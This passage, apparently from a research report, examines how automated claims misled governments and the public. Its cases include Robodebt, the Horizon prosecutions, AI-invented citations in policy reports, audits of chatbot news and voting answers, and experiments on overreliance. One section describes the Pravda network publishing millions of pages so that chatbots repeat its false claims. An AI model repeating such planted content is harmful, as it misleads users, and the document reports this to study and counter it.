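Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A document for ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change.

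The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed them for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 warning with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. His report concluded that the debts were accurate based on the available information, and ministers then cited the report against their critics.

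Several members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal, and other recipients could not cite the decisions because the tribunal did not publish them. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised against averaging, but officials never had the firm finalise its draft advice. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser said that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion.

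The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people the royal commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four.

Senior officials had good reasons to doubt Robodebt's calculation, but the government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion. Automation bias is therefore a poor explanation for why the scheme lasted so long. Others deferred, including recipients who paid because the government had written to say they owed money, and an Ombudsman who accepted the departments' account.

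### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

In Britain, sub-postmasters run local post offices under contract to the Post Office. From about 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, and the sub-postmaster counted the actual cash. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office usually demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the difference.

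Software faults could make Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015, staff at a branch serving Dalmellington in Scotland recorded an £8,000 cash delivery, and the screen froze. Each time they pressed a key to continue, Horizon recorded the delivery again. It registered £32,000 in total, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

The Post Office was the alleged victim of the shortfalls, and it also investigated them and brought many of the criminal cases itself. A sub-postmaster who could not explain a shortfall faced a charge of theft. Some had entered false cash figures to make the accounts balance, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Many pleaded guilty to that charge in the hope of avoiding prison. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon.

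The courts' approach to computer evidence made these charges hard to fight. A 1984 Act required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, considered this burdensome and unnecessary, and Parliament repealed the rule in 1999. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it was not. This makes sense for a till or a breath-testing device, since trials would take much longer if prosecutors had to prove that every machine worked. But the evidence of Horizon's faults was in Fujitsu and Post Office records that the sub-postmasters could not search.

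Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault and asked for more of its records, but the trial went ahead without many of them. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal overturned her conviction and 38 others. It found that the Post Office had treated a figure from an unreliable system as a real loss, and had in effect required defendants to prove that no loss had occurred.

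A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, heard from 298 witnesses. It found that Post Office bosses should have known that Horizon was faulty but continued to treat its data as always accurate, as Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, according to *Will anyone be held to account for the Post Office scandal?* (The Spectator Australia, 2025).

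### Fraud accusations in the Netherlands and Michigan

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud or made them repay a year's benefit over small mistakes. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose applications for review. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials reviewed high-risk applications without knowing why the model had selected them. But much of the harm came from the harsh repayment rule, which Dutch courts upheld for years. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

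Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. Like Robodebt, it sometimes averaged a person's earnings over a period in which they had varied. It also sent questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated silence as evidence of fraud. The state later reviewed its decisions and found that accusations of fraud were wrong in 85% of the 40,195 cases that MiDAS had decided alone and in 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much they helped, but their involvement did not prevent thousands of false accusations.

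Of these systems, only the Dutch model depended on machine learning. Robodebt used division, and Horizon was accounting software. These cases are good evidence of what institutions can do with an automated claim, though weak evidence of how accurate today's AI systems are. In each country, the accused had to disprove the claim, often without seeing how it had been produced. Officials gave little weight to what people said about their own jobs or branches, which may be a testimonial injustice if prejudice about people on benefits played a part. In Australia and Britain, the practice continued for years despite warnings from inside the institution.

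An accountant could find the error in the Robodebt example by hand, but a claimant whom an opaque model has flagged as a likely fraud may have no calculation to check.

### Invented references in policy documents

Automated claims can also enter government through the reports that officials use to justify a policy. If an LLM has invented a reference in such a report, the most useful question is how well the remaining evidence supports the recommendation.

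Deloitte's Australian branch charged the government about A$440,000 for a 2025 review of the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report contained references to nonexistent academic work and an invented quotation from a judge in Deanna Amato's case, which had discredited automated debts. According to *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*, Deloitte acknowledged that generative AI had caused errors in footnotes and references. The firm published a corrected version with 14 fewer references and repaid part of its fee.

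The government said the recommendations had not changed. They might have rested on Deloitte's own examination of the system, which would not depend on the references. Rudge, however, argued that nobody could trust the recommendations when the report's foundations were unsound.

Deloitte had a similar problem in Canada. Its plan to address a shortage of health workers in Newfoundland and Labrador attributed nonexistent studies to real researchers (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). The Independent, a local news site, found the false citations. Deloitte corrected them and reissued the report.

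In May 2025 the White House published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. Journalists at the news site NOTUS found that at least seven studies it cited did not exist, and an epidemiologist told them she had not written a paper on adolescent anxiety listed under her name. The Washington Post then found web links containing "oaicite", a marker associated with ChatGPT. The White House called the errors formatting issues and replaced the report within hours. The report mainly described problems and left most policy proposals to a later strategy, so no recommendation depended on the missing studies. However, it cited some of them as evidence that doctors prescribe too many drugs to children, a claim that could influence later policy.

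South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 because at least six of its 67 academic references were false. ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* credits the discovery to the newspaper News24, which had journal editors confirm that the articles did not exist. Techdirt's *South Africa Used AI To Write Its Now Withdrawn AI Policy* credits Damien Charlotin, who also keeps the database of court cases and had written software to look for invented citations. African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026) reports that the Cabinet had already approved the draft. It proposed an AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator. Maruccia (2026), in *A government used AI to write its AI regulations*, expects most of these proposals to return in the revised draft, which suggests that they did not depend on the false references.

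Two international bodies also published reports with faulty references. Researchers at a German university found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (2026) notes that the agency later issued a revised version. Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* describes a report that the bank took down after Retraction Watch asked about its sources. By then, people had downloaded it 133 times.

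### A policy that needed its references

The references mattered much more in a dispute over American grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required every programme it funded to teach "body literacy", which it described as understanding how a healthy body works. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that HHS cited seven articles in support. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and health groups that sued, checked each citation. Two of the articles did not exist. Three citations named real authors but the wrong journals, and the real articles that HHS might have meant did not support its claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but HHS had cited it in a statement about adolescents.

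The law requires 75% of the programme's money to go to approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. HHS had conceded that hardly any standards existed for teaching body literacy. Without good studies, it had no legal basis for requiring the subject in the part of the programme funded by that 75%.

Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new policy in August 2026 while the lawsuit continues. He wrote that such citations were a hallmark of AI, but he was inferring this from the type of error and did not establish which tool, if any, HHS had used. He did not restore the grants that HHS had cancelled in June, so the plaintiffs got only part of what they wanted (Langreo, 2026).

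HHS officials probably chose to favour body literacy first and looked for support afterwards, as policymakers often do, so an invented article is unlikely to have persuaded them. A false reference can still give a policy credibility with judges, legislators and the public, even if it did not change the minds of the people who wrote the policy. Experiments on persuasion would miss this form of epistemic power because they measure changes in the reader's opinion.

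### Chatbots that draft and advise

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed probably the first law there written by a chatbot. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor, gave ChatGPT a 49-word instruction to draft an ordinance that would stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. All 36 councillors voted for it, and Rosário did not reveal how he had written it until it had become law. The council's president called this a dangerous precedent.

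Rosário said ChatGPT also contributed ideas he had not asked for, including a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a stolen meter. The source of that idea matters more than who wrote the sentences. Legislators have always used drafts by staff, lobbyists and other legislatures, but the deadline was a policy choice that began with a chatbot. Still, Rosário read the draft and liked it, and his colleagues could judge a short ordinance about water meters, including whether 30 days was reasonable, without trusting ChatGPT. A 300-page bill with many cross-references would be much harder to judge this way.

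Some governments now plan to use LLMs for more complicated rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that the department's chief lawyer wanted the rules to be good enough rather than perfect. Leaders of the US House of Representatives announced in 2025 that they would give thousands of staff access to Microsoft's Copilot.

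Published evaluations of such assistants are mixed. In a 2025 trial with 20,000 British civil servants, participants estimated that Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day. A smaller trial at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings made staff more productive. In that trial, 22% of the users who answered a question about hallucinations said they had noticed some, a figure that doesn't account for hallucinations users missed.

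Politicians also ask chatbots for advice. Ulf Kristersson said in 2025, when he was Sweden's prime minister, that he often used them for a second opinion. New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The records show his questions and the answers, but not whether he acted on the answers or had already heard the same thing from his officials.

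### Sorting consultation responses

Governments often invite the public to comment on a proposal, and officials then have to read thousands of responses. The British government has built a tool called Consult that uses an LLM to identify the main themes and label each response with the themes it mentions.

The Scottish Government tested Consult on about 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The published evaluation gave it an F1 score of 0.76, which is roughly what a tool would get if it missed a quarter of the correct labels and a quarter of the labels it gave were wrong. The evaluation found that the errors made almost no difference to how the themes ranked.

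In a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, which is about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can only have checked a sample.

An Australian trial was much less favourable. In 2024 the country's financial regulator, ASIC, had an older LLM, Llama 2, and its own staff summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that an LLM had written some of the summaries gave the human ones 81% of the available marks and the LLM's 47%. They found that the LLM often missed a submission's emphasis and context. Newer models would probably do better, and five submissions are a small test. But the task was closer than labelling to what a policy adviser needs, because it involved finding the passages relevant to the regulator and explaining them.

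### How a summary can steer policy by omission

A summary can mislead officials even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a council consults on a plan to replace a bus route with minibuses that passengers book on an app. It receives 2,000 responses, mostly about fares and the timetable. Fourteen are from wheelchair users, who point out that the minibuses have no ramp. This may be the only problem raised that makes the plan unlawful. The council uses an LLM to summarise the responses, and it lists each theme that appears in at least 5% of them. The missing ramp appears in only 0.7%, so the summary groups it under "other concerns" without describing it.

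An official who checks the summary against the responses it quotes will find no mistake. She would discover the omission only by reading responses the summary does not mention, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. The usual measures would not help her much either, because a tool that missed all 14 responses would still have labelled the other 99.3% correctly and ranked the main themes in the same order. In the experiment on flawed explanations described earlier, people were also much worse at noticing a missing step than a contradiction.

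Summaries can lose qualifications as well as whole topics. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) found that LLM summaries of scientific papers were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to make a broader claim than the research supported. A minister might read that a school programme reduces absence when the study found this only among younger pupils in one city.

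Officials also leave things out, because they are tired, know what their minister wants to hear, or stop reading after the first few hundred letters. An LLM that labels all 2,000 responses may find the 14 wheelchair users that a hurried official would miss, if asked to look for rare objections. But a tool that every department uses may repeatedly miss the same kind of response.

### Unnoticed errors and unaided officials

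Nearly all of these cases became public because someone outside the government checked a claim and could publicise the result. Many other people receive a wrong debt notice and pay it, and many reports have no critic willing to look up 67 references. The Next Web points out that the six false citations in the South African case are only the ones News24 caught. Like the database of court cases, these examples cannot show how often people rely on false claims, and they probably underrepresent omissions and slanted summaries.

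ABP Live cites a rough estimate that over 2.5% of academic papers published in 2025 contain at least one potentially hallucinated citation, up from 0.3% in 2024. The rate for government reports could be higher or lower.

A case report also cannot establish that people would have made fewer mistakes without the system. Researchers misused sources before chatbots existed. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge combined earlier studies and found that about 12% of references contained a major error, such as citing an article that did not support the claim. Three of the HHS citations could have been mistakes of this kind, but citations to articles that do not exist are much harder to explain without an LLM.

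The comparison with manual work is clearer for Robodebt, because the earlier manual reviews required officials to seek evidence from recipients or employers before raising a debt. But nobody has published an error rate for the manual process to compare with the automated one. For policy documents, auditors could check every reference in a random sample of government reports from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

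## Surveys of use and audits of answers

The court cases and inquiries described so far began when somebody noticed an error. Most people who ask a chatbot about a benefit rule or a candidate never find out whether the answer was right. Researchers need both surveys of use and audits of answers to estimate how often these people are misled.

### Who uses AI for news and voting

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, found that 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Only 1% said AI was their main source of news. Weekly use was highest among the youngest adults (17%) and people very interested in news (19%). Weekly use grew mostly in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern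 and eastern Europe. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports no rise in Britain or the United States.

Other surveys produce quite different figures, partly because they ask different questions. Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026) reports that the British media regulator Ofcom interviewed 5,397 adults and found that 21% had used AI for news in the past month. That figure includes people who had done so only once.

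The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries in August and September. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) puts weekly use of AI for news at 8% overall and 12% in the United States. In the six countries with earlier data, weekly use for news rose from 3% in 2024 to 9% in 2026. Santamato's *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* (2026) reports that the share who used AI to find information of any kind rose from 11% to 38% over the same period.

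The broader figure is probably the better guide to the use of AI for civic questions, because someone who asks a chatbot whether she can vote without a passport, or whether a new tax applies to her, may not think of the answer as news. Many people also see AI-written answers without looking for them. In the nine-country survey, 57% of respondents had come across AI in a search engine in the past week.

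There is less evidence about voting. Luettgau and colleagues estimated from a survey that 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 British general election. For the May 2026 elections in England, Scotland and Wales, Ofcom found that people's main sources were broadcast news and the parties' own communications.

### Usage logs

Company records don't depend on users' memories, but they rarely separate political uses from others. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues used a program to classify a large sample of messages to OpenAI's chatbot. About 24% of the messages sought information, up from 14% a year earlier, but that category includes recipes and football results as well as election rules.

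A more specialised log comes from ChatEurope (2026), a project by European media organisations whose chatbot answers questions about the European Union using only their articles. It received roughly 180 messages a day, or about 89,700 in 16 months. ChatGPT received about as many every three seconds in mid-2025 as ChatEurope did in those 16 months, according to Chatterji and colleagues' figures. A carefully sourced chatbot can do little for public knowledge if people ask their questions elsewhere. ChatEurope also found that many users wanted answers about their own circumstances, which news articles could not provide.

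### Use is not the same as trust

In the 48-market survey, 20% of people said they trusted news from chatbots, with 44% of users and 17% of non-users saying so. Most of the distrust therefore comes from non-users, who will rarely be misled by chatbots directly. The survey cannot show whether people use chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use.

Reported trust also depends on what people are asked. In the nine-country survey, 72% of those who used AI for news said they trusted the answers. People may trust answers they remember reading more than they trust chatbot news in general. Separate BBC research found that just over a third of British adults completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

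Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute thinks people turn to AI for information more because it is easy to use than because they trust it, according to Son Dakika's *Reuters Enstitüsü raporunda Türkiye'de habere güven yüzde 28'e geriledi* (2026). If so, falling trust might not reduce use much.

Whether users check the answers is also uncertain. In 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so the 4% amounts to nearly half of those users. That share seems high given the earlier finding that fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked through to verify it. The two groups differ, since many people see a search summary without wanting news, but people may also exaggerate how often they check.

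### What federal judges report

The best survey of judges so far is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, the researchers emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in the United States, and 112 replied. About 62% of respondents had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, and 22% used one weekly or daily. Respondents used legal research products more than general chatbots.

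When the same survey asked about tasks, however, 51% said they did not use AI in their work, although only 38% had said they never used any of the listed tools. Fifteen judges gave contradictory answers, including three who had reported using a tool every week. Some may not count using an AI feature inside a familiar legal database as using AI.

Legal research was the most common task, at 30%. Only two judges (1.8%) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and another two said they used it to make decisions. Use by staff was somewhat higher, although some judges said they did not know what their staff did. One law clerk finished a legal memo and, out of curiosity, had an AI system write its own version. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. One judge, who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, reported being unlikely to discover invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless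 the other side pointed them out.

### What a 22% response rate means

Choosing judges at random prevents researchers from picking those they expect to be interesting, but it does not control who replies. Of the 112 judges who replied, 25 used AI weekly or daily. The share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the 390 judges who did not reply used AI that often, to 83%, if all of them did.

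Neither extreme is plausible, but smaller differences between the judges who replied and those who did not would also change the result. If those who did not reply were half as likely to use AI, the share for the whole sample would be about 14% instead of 22%. If they were one and a half times as likely, it would be 31%. The usual margin of error, about seven points either way for this figure, covers only chance in which judges were sampled, and would be the same even if none of the judges who did not reply used AI.

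Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer the survey, which would make AI use look more common than it is. But the survey took place two months after two federal judges publicly admitted that their staff had used AI in faulty orders, so other judges may have been reluctant to report using it.

Bankruptcy judges were more likely to reply than district judges, and they also used AI more. But weighting the replies by the actual number of judges of each type leaves the share who use AI weekly or daily at about 22%. Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey provides almost no evidence about them.

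### Officials and legislative staff

There is less evidence about other officials. In *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024), Jonathan Bright and colleagues surveyed 938 British public service workers, including teachers, social workers and health staff. They found that 22% used generative AI and 45% knew of its use in their area of work. Those figures are now old, and few respondents did work similar to advising ministers.

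A claim that 20% of US state legislative staff use AI is hard to interpret without the survey date, the question and the number of respondents. Among the judges, asking a different question changed the share of non-users by about 13 percentage points. In the six countries with earlier data, the share of the public using generative AI weekly rose from 34% to 51% in one year. Survey answers from judges and officials don't show whether AI changed a decision.

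### How often chatbots get the news wrong

The largest set of graded news answers comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether they added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting.

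They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% counts answers with significant problems of any kind, not only false statements. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included giving no source or citing a page that does not support the claim. Accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers. Gemini raises the average a good deal, and the other three assistants together had significant problems in about 34% of their answers.

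Error rates depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could therefore have produced a much higher or lower total. The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of the questions.

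The audit's design probably made the sourcing figure worse than it would be for ordinary users. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Few people do this, and it gave the assistant another way to fail. The journalists who graded the answers worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers and want regulators to act. They were well qualified to recognise errors, but the result would have been more convincing if a second group without that interest had also graded the answers. The audit did not grade ordinary search results or newspaper articles by the same rules for comparison.

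The study's results are a poor estimate of current error rates because the answers date from May and June 2025 and companies have since replaced the models. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026.

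A chatbot's errors can also reduce the epistemic power of the sources it cites, even if nobody believes the errors. In one answer, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as fact and attributed it to the broadcaster. In the BBC's research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

### Tests of voting advice

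Researchers can grade a chatbot's advice on how to vote, even though there is no correct party, by inventing voters whose views match one party's programme and checking whether the chatbot recommends that party.

Before the Netherlands' election in October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority tested four chatbots with invented voters and compared their advice with that of established Dutch websites that match voters to parties. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. Several smaller parties almost never came first, even when the invented voter's views matched theirs.

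A test that measured only whether the advice leaned left or right could have missed this, since errors toward the two parties would partly cancel out. Parties positioned between those two would still lose votes if people followed the advice. Real voters might get better advice than the invented ones by asking follow-up questions, or they might ask which parties support cheaper childcare and decide for themselves.

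In early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news site Proof News and researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked American election officials and other experts to grade five models' answers to questions about how to vote. The experts rated about half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, for example because they could stop someone from voting. The testers used developer interfaces, so the answers may have differed from those on the companies' public websites. All five models are now obsolete.

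### The dispute over political slant

Many researchers have tested chatbots with questionnaires that place people on a political scale. David Rozado gave 11 of these tests to 24 LLMs in *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), and most of the conversational models scored left of centre.

Paul Röttger and colleagues (2024) criticised this method in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They found that models gave different answers when they did not have to choose one of the questionnaire's options, and that small changes in wording could alter the result. Few people ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with a list of propositions, so even a stable score would be weak evidence of the answers users normally see.

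In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats generally saw the leading models as slanted to the left, although Republicans saw more slant. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

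This is closer to ordinary use, but perceived slant is not necessarily a fault. If one party makes a false claim about crime figures, an accurate answer will sound hostile to that party. An answer can also seem balanced because it gives a well-supported claim and a baseless one a paragraph each. Even an accurate answer can be slanted, for example if a chatbot lists four true arguments for a tax but only one of the four true arguments against it.

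Testers can detect that kind of imbalance with paired requests. They ask a model for the best case for a policy, then the best case against it, and compare the quality of the two answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published such a test in 2025. An LLM graded the answers, so a bias shared by the grader and the tested models could go unnoticed.

The measured rate of bias also depends on which answers are counted. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias, but most ChatGPT answers had nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were political, a rate of 0.01% across all answers would mean a rate of 1% among the political ones.

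A study of influence would best measure what readers believe afterwards. Some experiments on political opinion found that slanted answers can shift people's views, but auditors and experimenters have seldom used the same questions and models.

### Planted content and the sources behind answers

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat whatever it finds there, so someone can try to influence its answers by publishing many pages. The Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian claims, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims and reported that they repeated the claims 33% of the time.

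Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* When they tested four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's websites, sometimes to warn that the sites were unreliable. The references were mostly in answers to narrow questions that reputable sources had hardly covered.

NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network was promoting, and worded some questions as a person trying to spread propaganda might, so its test shows what can happen when someone asks about a planted claim, not how often ordinary users encounter one. Both results show that planted material can reach answers. Alyukov and colleagues' account is more plausible than the idea that the network has broadly corrupted the models, because it explains why the references clustered around obscure topics. It also suggests that reputable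 publishers could help by covering those topics.

### From a wrong answer to a changed vote

An error influences a decision only if someone asks the question, receives the error, believes it and acts on it. Each step reduces the number of people affected. Suppose a country with ten million voters is holding a referendum. All the rates in this table are invented:

| Step | Share of the previous group | People remaining |
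|---|---|---|
| Ask a chatbot about the referendum | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| Receive an error relevant to their choice | 20% | 200,000 |
| Believe it and do not learn otherwise | 40% | 80,000 |
| Switch sides because of it | 5% | 4,000 |

The chatbot has changed 0.04% of the votes. The effect on the result depends on which side the errors favour. If half favour each side, they cancel out. If 60% favour one side, that side gains 2,400 voters and loses 1,600, and its margin improves by 1,600 votes. If all of them favour the same side, its margin improves by 8,000. A small error rate with a consistent slant can therefore affect an election more than a large error rate with no slant.

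Multiplying averages can also give the wrong total. Suppose half of the people who ask know the subject well. They ask precise questions, so 10% receive an error, and 10% of the people who receive one believe it. Among the other half, 30% receive an error and 70% of those people believe it. The averages are still 20% and 40%, but 110,000 people believe an error instead of 80,000. Readers cannot detect this difference from surveys and audits that report only averages.

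The calculation also needs a comparison with what people would have read otherwise. If campaign leaflets would have misled 3,000 of the same voters into switching, the chatbot adds only 1,000, and if the leaflets would have misled 6,000, the chatbot has reduced the harm. The calculation also leaves out people whom a chatbot influences with accurate but one-sided information.

The number of users matters much less for policy and legal judgement than for public opinion. A single judge or minister who believes one wrong answer can change the outcome for everyone the decision covers, yet would hardly show up in a national survey.

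## Experiments on reducing uncritical deference

A chatbot's error does less harm if users notice it before they act on it. Researchers have tested many ways to help users notice errors, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most of these into methods that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and methods that help people understand how reliable the system is. A warning to ignore the system completely would also stop people from accepting wrong outputs, so a useful experiment has to measure whether they still accept correct ones.

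### When fewer accepted errors are an improvement

Suppose an AI system recommends a yes-or-no decision in each of 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. An office introduces a measure that makes its staff more cautious:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 | 6 |
| Right outputs rejected | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 17 | 21 |

The measure has halved the number of accepted errors, but staff now make four more wrong decisions in total. It is an improvement only if accepting a wrong output does more than 10/6 (about 1.7) times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

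Whether the measure prevents more harm than it causes depends on the decision. Suppose wrongly stopping a family's benefit does £900 of harm and wrongly continuing one does £300. If all the outputs recommend stopping a benefit, the measure prevents £5,400 of harm and causes £3,000. If they all recommend continuing one, it prevents £1,800 and causes £9,000.

Rejecting a correct output doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If staff send the file to a colleague who gets it right, the ten extra rejections only take up that colleague's time. But the measure may also slow down every case, and two extra minutes per case would total more than three hours.

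The same measure becomes harder to justify as the system improves. Suppose the system is wrong in only five cases, and staff respond to correct and wrong outputs at the same rates as before. The measure would then prevent staff from accepting 1.5 wrong outputs but lead them to reject about 12 more correct ones. It would be justified only if accepting a wrong output did almost eight times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

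### Explanations

Explanations should give users something to check, but they can also make people accept more of an AI system's recommendations, whether these are right or wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found this in 2021, as *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and found that neither explanations nor a display of the system's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI systems performed together.

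Most of those systems were not LLMs. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations written by GPT-4o. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional LLM called Theta, which was right half of the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither:

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
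|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants saw Theta's reply before answering, so these figures include people who would have chosen the same answer without it. The researchers also picked questions that most people get wrong, which explains why participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only Theta's reply.

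Explanations without sources raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about five. If a system is usually right, such explanations could improve decisions overall while making people more likely to accept its errors. They also discouraged follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65% of participants wanted to ask one if they saw only the answer, compared with 28% if they also saw an explanation.

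Lack and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can trust a system more because it offers an explanation, even when its content is random. They argue that AI literacy training should caution people against asking models for their reasons. However, Kim and colleagues' results suggest that avoiding explanations would also lead people to reject more right answers.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

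*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations reduced overreliance only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Suppose a system tells a caseworker that a family's income is too high for a grant. A paragraph about the eligibility rules would make this sound authoritative, but she would still have to read the whole file to check it. A link to the two payslips that the system added together would let her check the sum in a few seconds. The court assistant for debt cases in Los Angeles took a similar approach, linking each recommendation to a passage in the file.

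Some explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment were easy to check because they contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

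The form of the explanation may matter too. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations, displayed confidence levels and questions from the AI system did most to limit overreliance when the system was wrong. Visual explanations and charts of the system's past performance did less.

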